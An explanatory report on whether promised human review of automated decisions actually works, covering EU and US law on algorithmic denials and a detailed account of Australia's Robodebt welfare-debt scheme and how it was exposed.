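# Promised and actual human review in automated welfare and insurance decisions

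## What human review of an automated decision is supposed to do

Governments and insurers use computers to help decide who receives a benefit, who must pay one back and which medical treatments insurance will cover. The computer may compare records, apply fixed rules or calculate a risk score, a number that ranks how likely an application is to be wrong or fraudulent. Many governments and insurers tell the public that a person checks the result. In human review, a person examines a case before or after the computer's result takes effect and has the power to change that result. In several large programmes, including Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare debts, this check was missing or too limited to change anything. Review is nominal when it officially exists but lacks the time, information, authority or freedom needed to change outcomes.

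Suppose a doctor in California asks a patient's health insurer to approve an operation. Software compares the request with the insurer's criteria for medical necessity, which determine whether a treatment is needed and therefore covered, and marks it as failing. The insurer refuses the request. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) requires the letter to the doctor to give the name and direct telephone number of the health professional responsible for the refusal, so the doctor can call that physician. Whether the physician reviewed the case in a way that could have helped the patient depends on what the physician was able to do before the letter went out.

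### Five conditions

Five conditions recur in regulators' guidance. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation text from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, covers all five and is the source of the bare score and mistaken alert examples below.

1. Time to look. An official who must clear 400 files in an eight-hour shift has little more than a minute for each.
2. Information about the case and about why the computer flagged it. A risk score of 0.5, with no explanation, gives the reviewer no idea what the number rests on or how it compares with other scores.
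3. Competence. A physician who has never treated stroke patients is poorly placed to judge how much rehabilitation one of them needs.
4. Authority to decide otherwise. A manager sees that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but has never received instructions for changing the system.
5. Freedom from penalty for doing so. Staff who must justify every departure from the computer's result, and never their agreement with it, will learn to agree.

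The Dutch authority does not say how many minutes a review should take, because the time a reviewer needs depends on the decision, but it warns about daily quotas and commercial targets. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is slightly more specific. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes safeguards such as a maximum workload for each shift and a rule that reviewers do no other work while reviewing.

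A reviewer's information matters most when the computer did not have it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives two examples. A misplaced comma can turn an ordinary sum into an enormous one, which an algorithm flags as possible fraud and a person recognises as a typing error. An empty address field looks suspicious until someone learns that the claimant has a protected address. Rules and models capture the general pattern, and the reviewer is there to notice when a case does not fit it. A reviewer who sees only the computer's inputs and cannot contact the claimant can do little more than repeat the calculation.

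In practice, the conditions tend to fail together. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish jobcentres used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it but rarely did. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The Dutch authority, citing research on the same system, adds that staff had a handbook stating that the system recorded every change. A trainer who had helped to design the tool warned them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

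Even a reviewer who has all five may defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience, so competence alone does not prevent the bias. Explanations alone do not prevent it either. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations about antidepressants worsened their treatment choices when they came with simple, readable reasons. As one test, the Dutch authority proposes having reviewers decide some cases before they see the computer's output, then comparing their decisions with it.

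Reviewers' motives are harder to fix. A team at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, and the EDPS reports that the participants were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. They tended to put their employer's interests first. Protecting reviewers from punishment does little for claimants if the reviewers already share the employer's goals. Reviewers can also have biases of their own or distrust a tool that is more accurate than they are, so frequent overrides don't show that a reviewer is good.

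### Four arrangements that share a name

An organisation that says it has human review may mean any of four things.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Whose case nobody looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decides the case, using the computer's output as one input among others | Nobody's |
| Confirmation | Approves or rejects a finished result before it takes effect | Nobody's on paper; nearly everyone's if approval is a reflex |
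| Review on objection | Examines the case after the result, if the claimant asks | Everyone who does not object |
| Sampling | Checks a share of past decisions | Everyone outside the sample |

People who are meant to treat a system's output as advice can easily end up just confirming it. In 2017 police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that classed suspects as low, moderate or high risk for reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The researcher Ben Wagner has called this kind of arrangement "quasi-automation". The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should by default treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself, and design its safeguards accordingly.

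When review depends on an objection, the claimant has to learn of the decision, suspect that it is wrong and have the energy to contest it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), notes that such review happens only case by case, though the conditions that make it meaningful are much the same as for review in advance. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse, does not directly measure the accuracy of decisions nobody appealed, although organisations sometimes cite it as a measure of accuracy.

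Sampling can expose a faulty rule that no single file would reveal. The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10 percent of decision logs, and wants the sample to include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. But an auditor may find an error months after it left a claimant without rent money, so sampling works better as an addition to the other arrangements than as a replacement for them.

### Why institutions make the promise

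The promise of human review often has a legal function. EU law restricts decisions that computers make alone, and involving a person can take a system outside that restriction. In a letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of the Dutch parliament, the government reported that its data protection authority had concluded that automated risk selection needs no specific legislation if consequences for people follow only after meaningful human intervention. An agency that wants to use such a tool can therefore seek a statute or provide a reviewer, and providing a reviewer is usually quicker.

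In insurance, the promise may also be a term of the contract. If policy documents tell members that clinicians make coverage decisions, members who believe that software made them can sue. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) records that in February 2025 a federal court in Minnesota let breach-of-contract claims proceed against UnitedHealth, whose members allege that an AI model overrode their doctors.

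Human review is also meant to reassure people, an effect that researchers have tested in experiments on public trust. In a statement on a California State Senate page, Josh Becker, the state senator who introduced California's law on the subject, said it ensures that "the human element will always determine quality medical treatments for patients". Naming a reviewer can also serve to shift blame. The Dutch Data Protection Authority repeats researchers' warning that reviewers may be blamed for harm that began with the choice of a bad system or with its design.

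### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law that lays down safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

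Article 22 does not apply if there is enough human review before a decision is made. After a fully automated decision, the claimant can request human review as a safeguard.

The article does not specify how much human involvement is enough. EU guidelines quoted by the Dutch authority state that an organisation cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) describes a similar warning from the UK regulator that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Article 22A of the UK GDPR (*Automated individual decision-making*) now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The reformed rules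 took effect in February 2026, and in May the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations were applying the concept inconsistently.

The leading European case concerned a credit score. A woman called OQ in the court papers was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

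The CJEU rejected that division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it generally would not have the details.

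The ruling was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). In a letter in the records of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, the Dutch government interprets the ruling as covering cases in which a human makes the final decision, provided that the outcome depends mainly on the score. That reading is natural, and it matters well beyond credit because welfare agencies also give scores to officials. However, the Court based its decision on the weight of the score and did not examine what a bank employee did with OQ's file. It also did not define how much reliance is "strong", and it left the German court to decide whether a national exception allowed the scoring anyway.

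American law on medical claims generally allows only a clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary. California had this rule before the current software existed, and in 2024 its legislature added that an algorithm "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. A licensed physician or other competent professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. A similar federal rule has applied since January 2024 to Medicare Advantage, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people that private insurers deliver. It requires review by a physician or other professional with suitable expertise, as the Kansas Legislative Research Department explains.

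States differ on how much a computer may do before a human reviews the case. The American Medical Association contrasts Nebraska, where an algorithm may not be the "sole basis" of a denial, with Texas, where an automated system may not make an adverse determination even "partly". The weaker rule is more common. Of the seven state laws in Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026), five bar denials that rest on AI alone, and Iowa's expressly permits an algorithm to do the initial review. An insurer could try to satisfy a "sole basis" rule by having a clinician quickly sign the computer's recommendation.

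Arizona's legislators directly addressed the problem of doctors signing denials without reviewing them. State law already required the medical director, the insurer's physician who decides whether claims meet the medical necessity test, to sign a denial of prior authorisation, according to the Arizona House of Representatives (2025). Since 1 July 2026, the Arizona Legislature has also required the medical director to "individually review" each denial and exercise independent medical judgment. That requirement is hard to reconcile with batch sign-off, in which a reviewer approves many computer-prepared decisions with one action and without opening the files. Batch sign-off is the practice at issue in the litigation over Cigna's doctors.

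These statutes are strong on two of the five conditions, competence and authority, and weak on two others, time and freedom from penalty. California's section on health plans sets insurers deadlines of five business days in ordinary cases and 72 hours in urgent ones, but does not guarantee the physician a minimum amount of time with a file. It also does not protect a physician who approves more than the employer would like.

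### How strong the evidence is

Outsiders seldom watch a reviewer at work, so they rely on sources of very different strength. The verb used to report a claim should match its source, with "find" for courts and inquiries, "show" for leaked documents, "state" or "admit" for companies, and "allege" for plaintiffs.

A court finding carries the most weight because a judge has heard both sides and given reasons, but it covers only the points in dispute. An official inquiry by a royal commission, a parliamentary committee or an ombudsman (an independent official who investigates complaints against public bodies) can often look more widely at how an office worked, using its internal files and staff testimony. Its findings do not normally settle anyone's legal liability.

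Leaked documents show what an organisation wrote down or counted at the time, before it had a case to defend. But someone chose which documents to release, and a table of review times does not show what reviewers did in that time. A company's statement is good evidence when it admits something damaging, while a denial establishes only the company's position. A settlement is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because defendants often pay without admitting fault.

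Untested allegations are the weakest grade of evidence, and they remain untested when a court lets a suit proceed. An American judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit assumes that the plaintiffs' alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then give them a remedy. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that the company knew its model had a 90 percent error rate. In February 2025, the judge let part of that suit continue without deciding whether the figure was correct.

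## Australia's Robodebt and the removal of the officer's check

The Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Few automated schemes are as well documented. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023, and a Federal Court judge and an anti-corruption body have since published their own accounts. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme through Centrelink, its benefits service. The department first reduced what staff had to check before claiming that someone owed money, and in 2016 it removed them from most cases.

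### What an officer did before 2015

Centrelink pays income support fortnightly. Recipients report their earnings for each fortnight, and the payment falls once their income passes a threshold, as Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains. The department checked these reports by data matching, comparing them with the pay that employers had reported to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). A mismatch did not prove an overpayment, because a recipient might have written "Maccas" where the tax record had the company's proper name, or the employer might have given the wrong dates.

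Glenn (2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reports in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the matching turned up roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. The department ranked them by risk and investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious, because it could not afford to have staff check the rest. Carney (2018), a professor and former member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, puts the share investigated at around seven percent.

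A compliance officer handled each of these files and contacted the recipient if necessary. If an overpayment looked likely, the officer sent a legal notice requiring payslips or other proof of income. If the reply was missing or inadequate, the officer used statutory powers to obtain the employer's payroll records, which showed the pay for each fortnight. The officer then entered the fortnightly figures into a debt calculator and decided whether the person owed anything. A ten percent penalty was possible only if the officer was satisfied that the person had refused or failed to provide income information, or had knowingly or recklessly failed to declare income without a reasonable excuse.

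Officers could also use income averaging, dividing a year's income evenly across fortnights regardless of what the person earned in each one. The department's guidelines allowed this only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted". According to the Royal Commission's report, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers had averaged income in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the result matched their actual earnings.

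This check changed outcomes. According to figures that Glenn cites, about 17 to 25 percent of discrepancies each year between 2007 and 2010 led to no debt recovery after contact with the recipient. Nobody investigated the other 280,000 or so discrepancies, but these did not become debts, so any loss fell on the government. Under Robodebt, a discrepancy that nobody had examined could lead to a bill.

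### How averaging produces a false debt

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13. She correctly reports that she has no income while on benefits. Her former employer has told the ATO that it paid her A$26,000, but gave the whole year as the period of employment. Her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

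| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1 to 13 | Fortnights 14 to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | None | Full rate |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$450 |

Averaging assigns her A$1,000 of income in each fortnight in which she earned nothing. The calculation therefore cuts her entitlement by half of A$900, or A$450, in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. She owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. A ten percent penalty would raise it to A$6,435.

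The size of the error depends on the reported dates as much as on the income. If the employer had reported that the job ended halfway through the year, the same method would have spread her pay over only the first 13 fortnights, and she would have had no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year, and the Royal Commission found that the department often averaged across the entire year even when people had worked for only part of it. Glenn gives the example of a student who works for two weeks in each holiday. The employer may report a single period from the first shift to the last, including the months without work.

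Averaging does no harm to someone on the same wage all year, and for some people with uneven earnings it produces a smaller debt than the true one. But many benefit recipients are not in steady work. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings. The assumption is especially poor for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Because earnings can vary, the Social Security Act 1991 tied entitlement to actual fortnightly income, so that people would have support in the fortnights when they had little or nothing.

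### From a manual pilot to 20,000 notices a week

The department changed the process several times between 2015 and 2019. The versions differed in who looked at a case before the department raised a debt, and in what happened if the recipient did not reply.

| Version | Who looked at a case before a debt | If the recipient did not reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | A compliance officer, in about 20,000 cases a year | The officer could obtain payroll records from the employer |
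| Pilot and interim manual process, 2015 to 2016 | Department staff | In the interim process, an officer averaged the tax data by hand |
| Online Compliance Intervention, from July 2016 | Usually nobody, unless the computer rejected the recipient's evidence | The computer averaged the tax data and issued a debt notice |
| Revised online system, from February 2017 | An officer, if the recipient disputed the figures, lacked documents or had complicated income | Staff tried to telephone, but averaging could still follow |

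Services Australia, the agency that succeeded the department, dates the pilot to early 2015. The pilot covered 1,000 people in its first stage and 1,600 in its second. Staff at one site calculated the averaged debt before speaking to the recipient, while staff at another calculated it during the call. About 70 percent of the cases ended in a debt, with an average of A$2,546. Only 40 percent of recipients contacted the department after the first letter, a warning that a system that treated silence as grounds for a debt would decide most cases without hearing from the recipient.

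Only two percent of the people in the pilot appealed, which was below the department's normal rate but weak evidence of accuracy. By the time the department wrote up the results, reviewers had finished eight of the appeals and changed the outcome in seven, mostly because of slight miscalculations.

On 1 July 2015, the department began an interim process and set aside 100,000 discrepancies for manual assessment. Officers no longer asked employers for payroll records or sent legal notices. Instead, they sent a letter that asked the recipient to telephone and warned that after 21 days the department would decide based on the tax data. Recipients who called reached someone whom Glenn describes as "capable of listening to explanations, making judgements" and guiding them through the process. If a recipient didn't call or gave incomplete answers, the officer calculated the debt from the average.

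The debts could be unlawful even though a person worked on these cases. Beach (2026), in the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, dates the scheme from about July 2015, which includes the interim process. He records the government's admission that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging. Dividing a salary by 26 is the same mistake whether an officer or a computer does it. The older check had worked because the officer could find out what the person was paid in each fortnight. In the interim process, an officer still handled the case but without the employer's records. When recipients did not respond, the review was nominal because the officer lacked the information needed to reach a different answer.

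The Online Compliance Intervention began with about 1,000 cases in July 2016 and went into full operation that September. The department was soon sending about 20,000 notices a week, as many as it had once handled in a year, according to the Australian Senate. In early 2017 the department expected to carry out about 783,000 interventions that financial year. From July to December 2016, the program produced 217,403 letters and 133,282 debts, according to figures given to the Senate and reported by the Tasmanian Times.

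The computer sent the first letter to the recipient's online government account or last known address, giving them 21 days to go online and "confirm" the tax data. If they had not gone online within 14 days, it sent a reminder. When the reminder's deadline passed, it averaged the income, calculated a debt and generated the notice without an officer having to open the file. If a recipient supplied evidence that the program would not accept, it marked the case as an "error" and an officer decided whether the case needed manual assessment. Staff attention therefore went to people who had already managed to respond. The department did keep most people it had recorded as vulnerable out of the online system, but its records missed some who struggled to use it.

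The Royal Commission found that the scheme was designed to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement at the DHS end", meaning the Department of Human Services, and that the predicted savings depended on this. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) also describe saving labour costs as one of the scheme's purposes. The government had expected the budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this measure. Managers had little evidence from the earlier phases that the design would work without staff. Nobody had properly evaluated the manual version, and Glenn notes that its 100,000 cases were generally riskier than those that came later, so the full rollout may have included a larger proportion of people who owed nothing.

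Officers had previously investigated before a debt was raised, but now recipients had to object to a debt by asking for a reassessment or an internal review. Reaching someone who could help could be hard. A man whom Glenn calls Mr J spent 47 minutes on the telephone in December 2016 before a staff member told him that the calculation appeared to be wrong and he did not need to do anything. Two days later he still received a letter demanding A$92.28. The department removed the debt after he gave his earnings verbally.

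The department revised the online system in February 2017 and renamed it Employment Income Confirmation. Officers now handled a case if the recipient disputed any part of the assessment, had no payslips or bank statements, or reported complications such as compensation or paid parental leave. Staff also tried to telephone recipients who did not respond to two reminders. The changes did not restore the older rule that an officer had to look for the actual income before using an average, and people who remained silent or accepted the tax data could still receive averaged debts. A later version was called Check and Update Past Income, and the department continued to raise debts based solely on averaging until November 2019.

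The online system performed so badly that the department brought in large numbers of people on short-term contracts or through labour-hire firms to handle enquiries. Many lacked the necessary expertise, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, which also cites evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts unless people produced bank statements or payslips.

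### The burden of proof

The department previously had to gather evidence that a debt existed, but under Robodebt it presented an income figure that the recipient had to disprove. Glenn lists the end of requests to employers among the scheme's main efficiencies, and he observes that the project moved complex fact-finding and data entry from the department to the individual. Recipients had no power to compel an employer to answer.

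In the invented example, the woman would need payslips showing that she earned all A$26,000 in the first half of the year, and she might be looking for them five years later. The Royal Commission found that, at least at the start of the scheme, the department's website told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful. Some recipients were on bad terms with a former boss or did not want to reveal that they had been on benefits.

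The letters made the task harder. Until 20 January 2017 they gave no telephone number for the compliance team, and the Royal Commission found that staff had left it out deliberately to force people to respond online. Officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. The letters used phrases such as "You need to tell us", yet the department had not issued them under any of its legal powers to demand information. Crikey (2017) reported that recipients told senators they had been "fishing in the dark".

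Some former recipients did not reply because they had moved house or stopped checking their online accounts. Others did not understand the letter or thought that their dealings with Centrelink were long over. In every case, the computer filled in the missing income details with an average. The department's figures for 27 January 2017, which the Royal Commission cites, show averaged debts for 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those subject to the online system. Some first learned of the debt from a debt collector. Until early 2017, the system could also add the penalty automatically, although nobody had established that the person had done anything wrong.

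People who answered the first letter truthfully could still be given a false debt. The letter asked them to confirm the employer's name and their total earnings, and many did so because the annual total was right. Nobody warned them that the department would then spread that total over the employer's dates. A woman whom Glenn calls Ms C had studied and worked casually for several employers in 2013. She agreed with the totals on the screen and received a debt of A$4,386.09. She asked for a reassessment on 2 November 2016, and on 9 December a debt collection agency demanded immediate payment of the full amount. In January an officer reassessed the case manually and cut the debt by almost nine-tenths, to A$507.55.

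Few recipients were well placed to contest a figure from a government department. The debt notices did not explain how it was calculated, and a Senate inquiry heard that people tended to assume the department was right. Some went to support agencies to ask how they could pay a debt before anyone had suggested checking whether they owed it, according to the Parliament of Australia.

### What ministers and officials said

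Ministers and officials mostly said that nothing important had changed. They seldom claimed that an officer had read every file, but a listener could easily conclude that staff still investigated before anyone received a bill. The claim that nothing had changed began inside government. The Royal Commission found that the proposal prepared for Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated "falsely" that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income.

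The claim became important when recipients and whistleblowers went to the press in late 2016. According to Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, news articles reported that the department had removed human oversight before it raised debts. On 4 January 2017, the responsible minister, Christian Porter, was preparing for a television interview. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that the department's acting head, Barry Jackson, told him that the scheme was working as it should and used an approach about 30 years old.

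A briefing email that reached a ministerial adviser the same afternoon stated that the "methodology for assessing and calculating a debt has not changed" and that averaging applied only where a customer "chooses not to engage". Karen Harfield, who sent the email, knew almost nothing about averaging, and specialists had drafted the text. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the department continued to rely on the email's reasoning to advise ministers and defend the scheme. Jackson himself noticed that the justification relied on past practice and asked a colleague where the law authorised averaging. Two days later she replied that averaging was at least in the policy, and that lawyers had started on the legislation.

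The official account was partly true. The department had matched data for years, and Glenn was satisfied that the matching process itself had not changed. But the Royal Commission found that the "first and major difference" was in what followed the match. The department now treated employers' tax data as the primary source of income information and could raise debts from it without confirmation by the employer or the recipient. The Commission called the public line that the system had not changed a "falsehood". Averaging also applied to people who had never received a letter and those who had logged on and confirmed their annual income, as well as those who chose not to engage.

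On 25 January 2017 the department's spokesman, Hank Jongen, published a statement headed "Let's talk about facts", which rejected a newspaper editor's guess that about 90 percent of the assessments were wrong (Easton 2017, *Losing oxygen to leakers and the media, Centrelink's comms fall back*). The department could fairly dispute that guess, but its own data two days later put the share of people with averaged debts at 76 percent. That figure is not an error rate either, since some of those people did owe money, but it means that in about three cases out of four the department had claimed a debt based on an average. Glenn found it reassuring that about 20 percent of cases ended without a debt, much as under the older process. The comparison proves little, because under the older process the debts in the other 80 percent of cases had normally been based on payslips or payroll records.

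In March 2017 the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, told a Senate committee that the department was making refinements and that "the system should continue". SBS's *Senate committee investigates Centrelink debt recovery* lists changes including registered mail, simpler language, new website colours and 28 days to reply instead of 21. None of these required an officer to obtain the person's actual fortnightly income before the department raised a debt. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically revised it.

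At a Senate hearing, which Parliament of Australia footnotes date to 16 May 2017, the department's Jason McNamara said that it had no plans to return staff to manually assessing cases. If people gave wrong data to a compliance officer, he argued, "we also won't get the right outcome either". The Canberra Times' *DHS resists calls to restore staff to robo-debt program in Senate hearing* also reports his point that staff had never chosen who received the first letter. He was right that officers had not controlled the whole process. His argument about wrong data was weaker, because the Royal Commission's description of the older check shows that officers could go to the employer and did not depend on the recipient's word. At the same hearing Karen Healy, president of the Australian Association of Social Workers, said that removing human oversight had undermined public confidence in the system.

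The department kept its position for two more years. In 2018 the Ombudsman's office again questioned whether averaging was legal. Officials answered that averaging used the best available evidence and was applied only when customers had not taken the opportunity to provide information. The Royal Commission wrote that the officials had "fobbed off" the office.

On 19 November 2019 the department told staff that they would take over work previously done by computer averaging. SBS's *Centrelink halts 'extraordinary mess' robo-debt scheme targeting welfare recipients* reported that staff were to investigate further before deciding whether a debt existed, which had been the officer's job before 2015. The minister for government services, Stuart Robert, played down the change and spoke of a "small cohort" of people, according to The New Daily's *'Remarkable turnaround'* (2019). Beach later said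 that the government had unlawfully asserted debts against about 433,000 people.

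## How Robodebt was exposed and what followed

The government decided to stop raising debts from averaged income alone almost three years after the first wave of public complaints about Robodebt. Recipients could prove what they had earned but could not see how the Department of Human Services had calculated their debts. Officials who knew how the scheme worked had access to legal advice from 2014 that cast doubt on its legality.

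### Complaints from staff and recipients

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in the department, became concerned in 2015 that the new process did not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy and calculate a debt. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the Royal Commission's findings, she raised this with her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016, and later with her directors. On 25 January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of her department. Campbell emailed staff the same day, assuring them that the department had not changed how it assessed income, which was false. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

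Public complaints grew in December 2016. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* describes struggling families who received a debt notice at Christmas. Volunteers called #NotMyDebt collected recipients' accounts and published them online, and journalists reported that the department had removed staff from the process. The recipients' accounts showed that the scheme was producing false debts, many with the same cause, but they could not show how common false debts were, because people with correct debts had less reason to come forward.

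The government responded by attacking its critics in the media, and it singled out some of the recipients who had complained. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, then minister for human services, had abused his power by using information about recipients to distract from the scheme's problems and discourage discussion of them. By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

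A Senate committee questioned officials in public during 2017, and in June it recommended suspending the scheme until the department had made it fair. The government was not required to follow this advice and ignored it.

### Why the Ombudsman's report did not stop the scheme

Louise Macleod, a former senior assistant ombudsman, told the Royal Commission that a sharp rise in complaints led the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office to open its own investigation (InDaily, *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a 'red flag' for watchdog*, 2023). Unlike the campaigners, her office could ask for internal documents, and it asked for the legal advice on averaging. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, held much of the relevant information, while Human Services ran the scheme. A Social Services lawyer had advised in 2014 that a debt derived from averaging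 might not be consistent with the legislation.

The Attorney-General's Department sets out the Royal Commission's account of what happened next:

- On 16 January 2017 officials from both departments met the Ombudsman's staff. Nobody from Social Services mentioned the 2014 advice.
- Social Services then asked the same lawyer for new advice, and she wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this was wrong and that a colleague had put pressure on her.
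- On 19 February Macleod asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging. The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, decided to withhold the 2014 advice.
- On 24 February Macleod asked again. Human Services had meanwhile given her office a 2015 ministerial briefing that mentioned a need for legislative change.
- On 1 March Social Services sent both pieces of advice, with an explanation that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet its concerns. No such adjustment had taken place.

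The Royal Commission concluded that the two departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office and so thwarted one of the best opportunities to end the scheme.

The Ombudsman's staff worked out the legal problem despite the deception, so deception does not fully explain the outcome. The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes an appendix to the draft report of 10 March 2017 in which Macleod and her legal team explained how averaging worked, identified its faults and concluded that no statute authorised it. The office removed the appendix before publication, for reasons still unexplained. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, published the report in April without a finding on legality. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports that the Royal Commission criticised him for taking none of the possible steps to resolve the question, and held that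 the lack of a resolution should not have stopped him from including the draft text on it.

Another appendix to the published report contained a different statement about the law. In a letter, Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, wrote that his department was satisfied that the scheme complied with legislation. Pratt had not seen the 2014 advice and had not asked whether any existed. Both departments later cited Glenn's report, including Pratt's assurance, to defend the scheme. Michael Keenan, who became minister for human services in December 2017, told the Royal Commission that he had relied on the report. His briefing papers had credited the report with conclusions it did not contain.

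The Royal Commission found that Glenn's report had given Robodebt a "veneer of legitimacy" through "abstention from comment and a lack of clarity", and that the investigation had done "more harm than good". Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission's summary of events is less accurate, stating that the Ombudsman "determined" that the scheme met legislative requirements.

Human Services could easily have stopped averaging when Glenn's report came out, because it had already suspended the practice in February 2017 for people who had received a first letter but not completed the review. Averaging resumed in August, four months after the report was published.

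### Tribunal decisions that stayed private

Recipients who appealed far enough reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could re-examine the evidence and set a debt aside. On 8 March 2017, a month before Glenn's report, a tribunal member ruled that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence for the department's calculation. The department did not appeal. Its national manager of appeals later accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting the decision was correct.

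The ruling helped one person. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions in welfare cases, so other recipients and their lawyers could not use their reasoning. An appeal by the department might have produced a public judgment. The department avoided that risk by accepting each loss, and it could keep sending the same kind of debt notice to other recipients.

The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases going back to 2016, the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate, while in 114 it accepted averaging in the circumstances. The department therefore failed to justify its method in 79 percent of these 545 cases. That figure cannot be applied to the whole scheme, because the people who appealed were not typical. The 114 decisions were not necessarily mistakes, since averaging can be accurate if other evidence shows that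 someone's income was steady.

Terry Carney, one of the tribunal members who had ruled against the department, made the legal argument public in an article in April 2018. Others had already raised it. The barrister Peter Hanks criticised the scheme at a legal conference in July 2017, and Campbell received a summary by email that evening. Her successor, Renée Leon, learned of one of Carney's decisions from the department's chief lawyer in February 2018 and asked, "Did we make an error?" The lawyer said no. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and Social Services left it in draft.

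### Amato and the missing evidence

Unlike the tribunal, a court could give a public ruling with consequences beyond one claimant. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought two test cases in the Federal Court in 2019. After the first claimant, Madeleine Masterton, sued, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide.

The second claimant was Deanna Amato. The department had sent letters to her old address, and when she did not answer, it averaged her tax data, claimed A$2,754 including a penalty, and seized her tax refund. She had not known the debt existed, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). In September 2019 the department cut the debt to A$1.48, but this time the case continued. That same month, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the department that aspects of averaging did not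 comply with the law.

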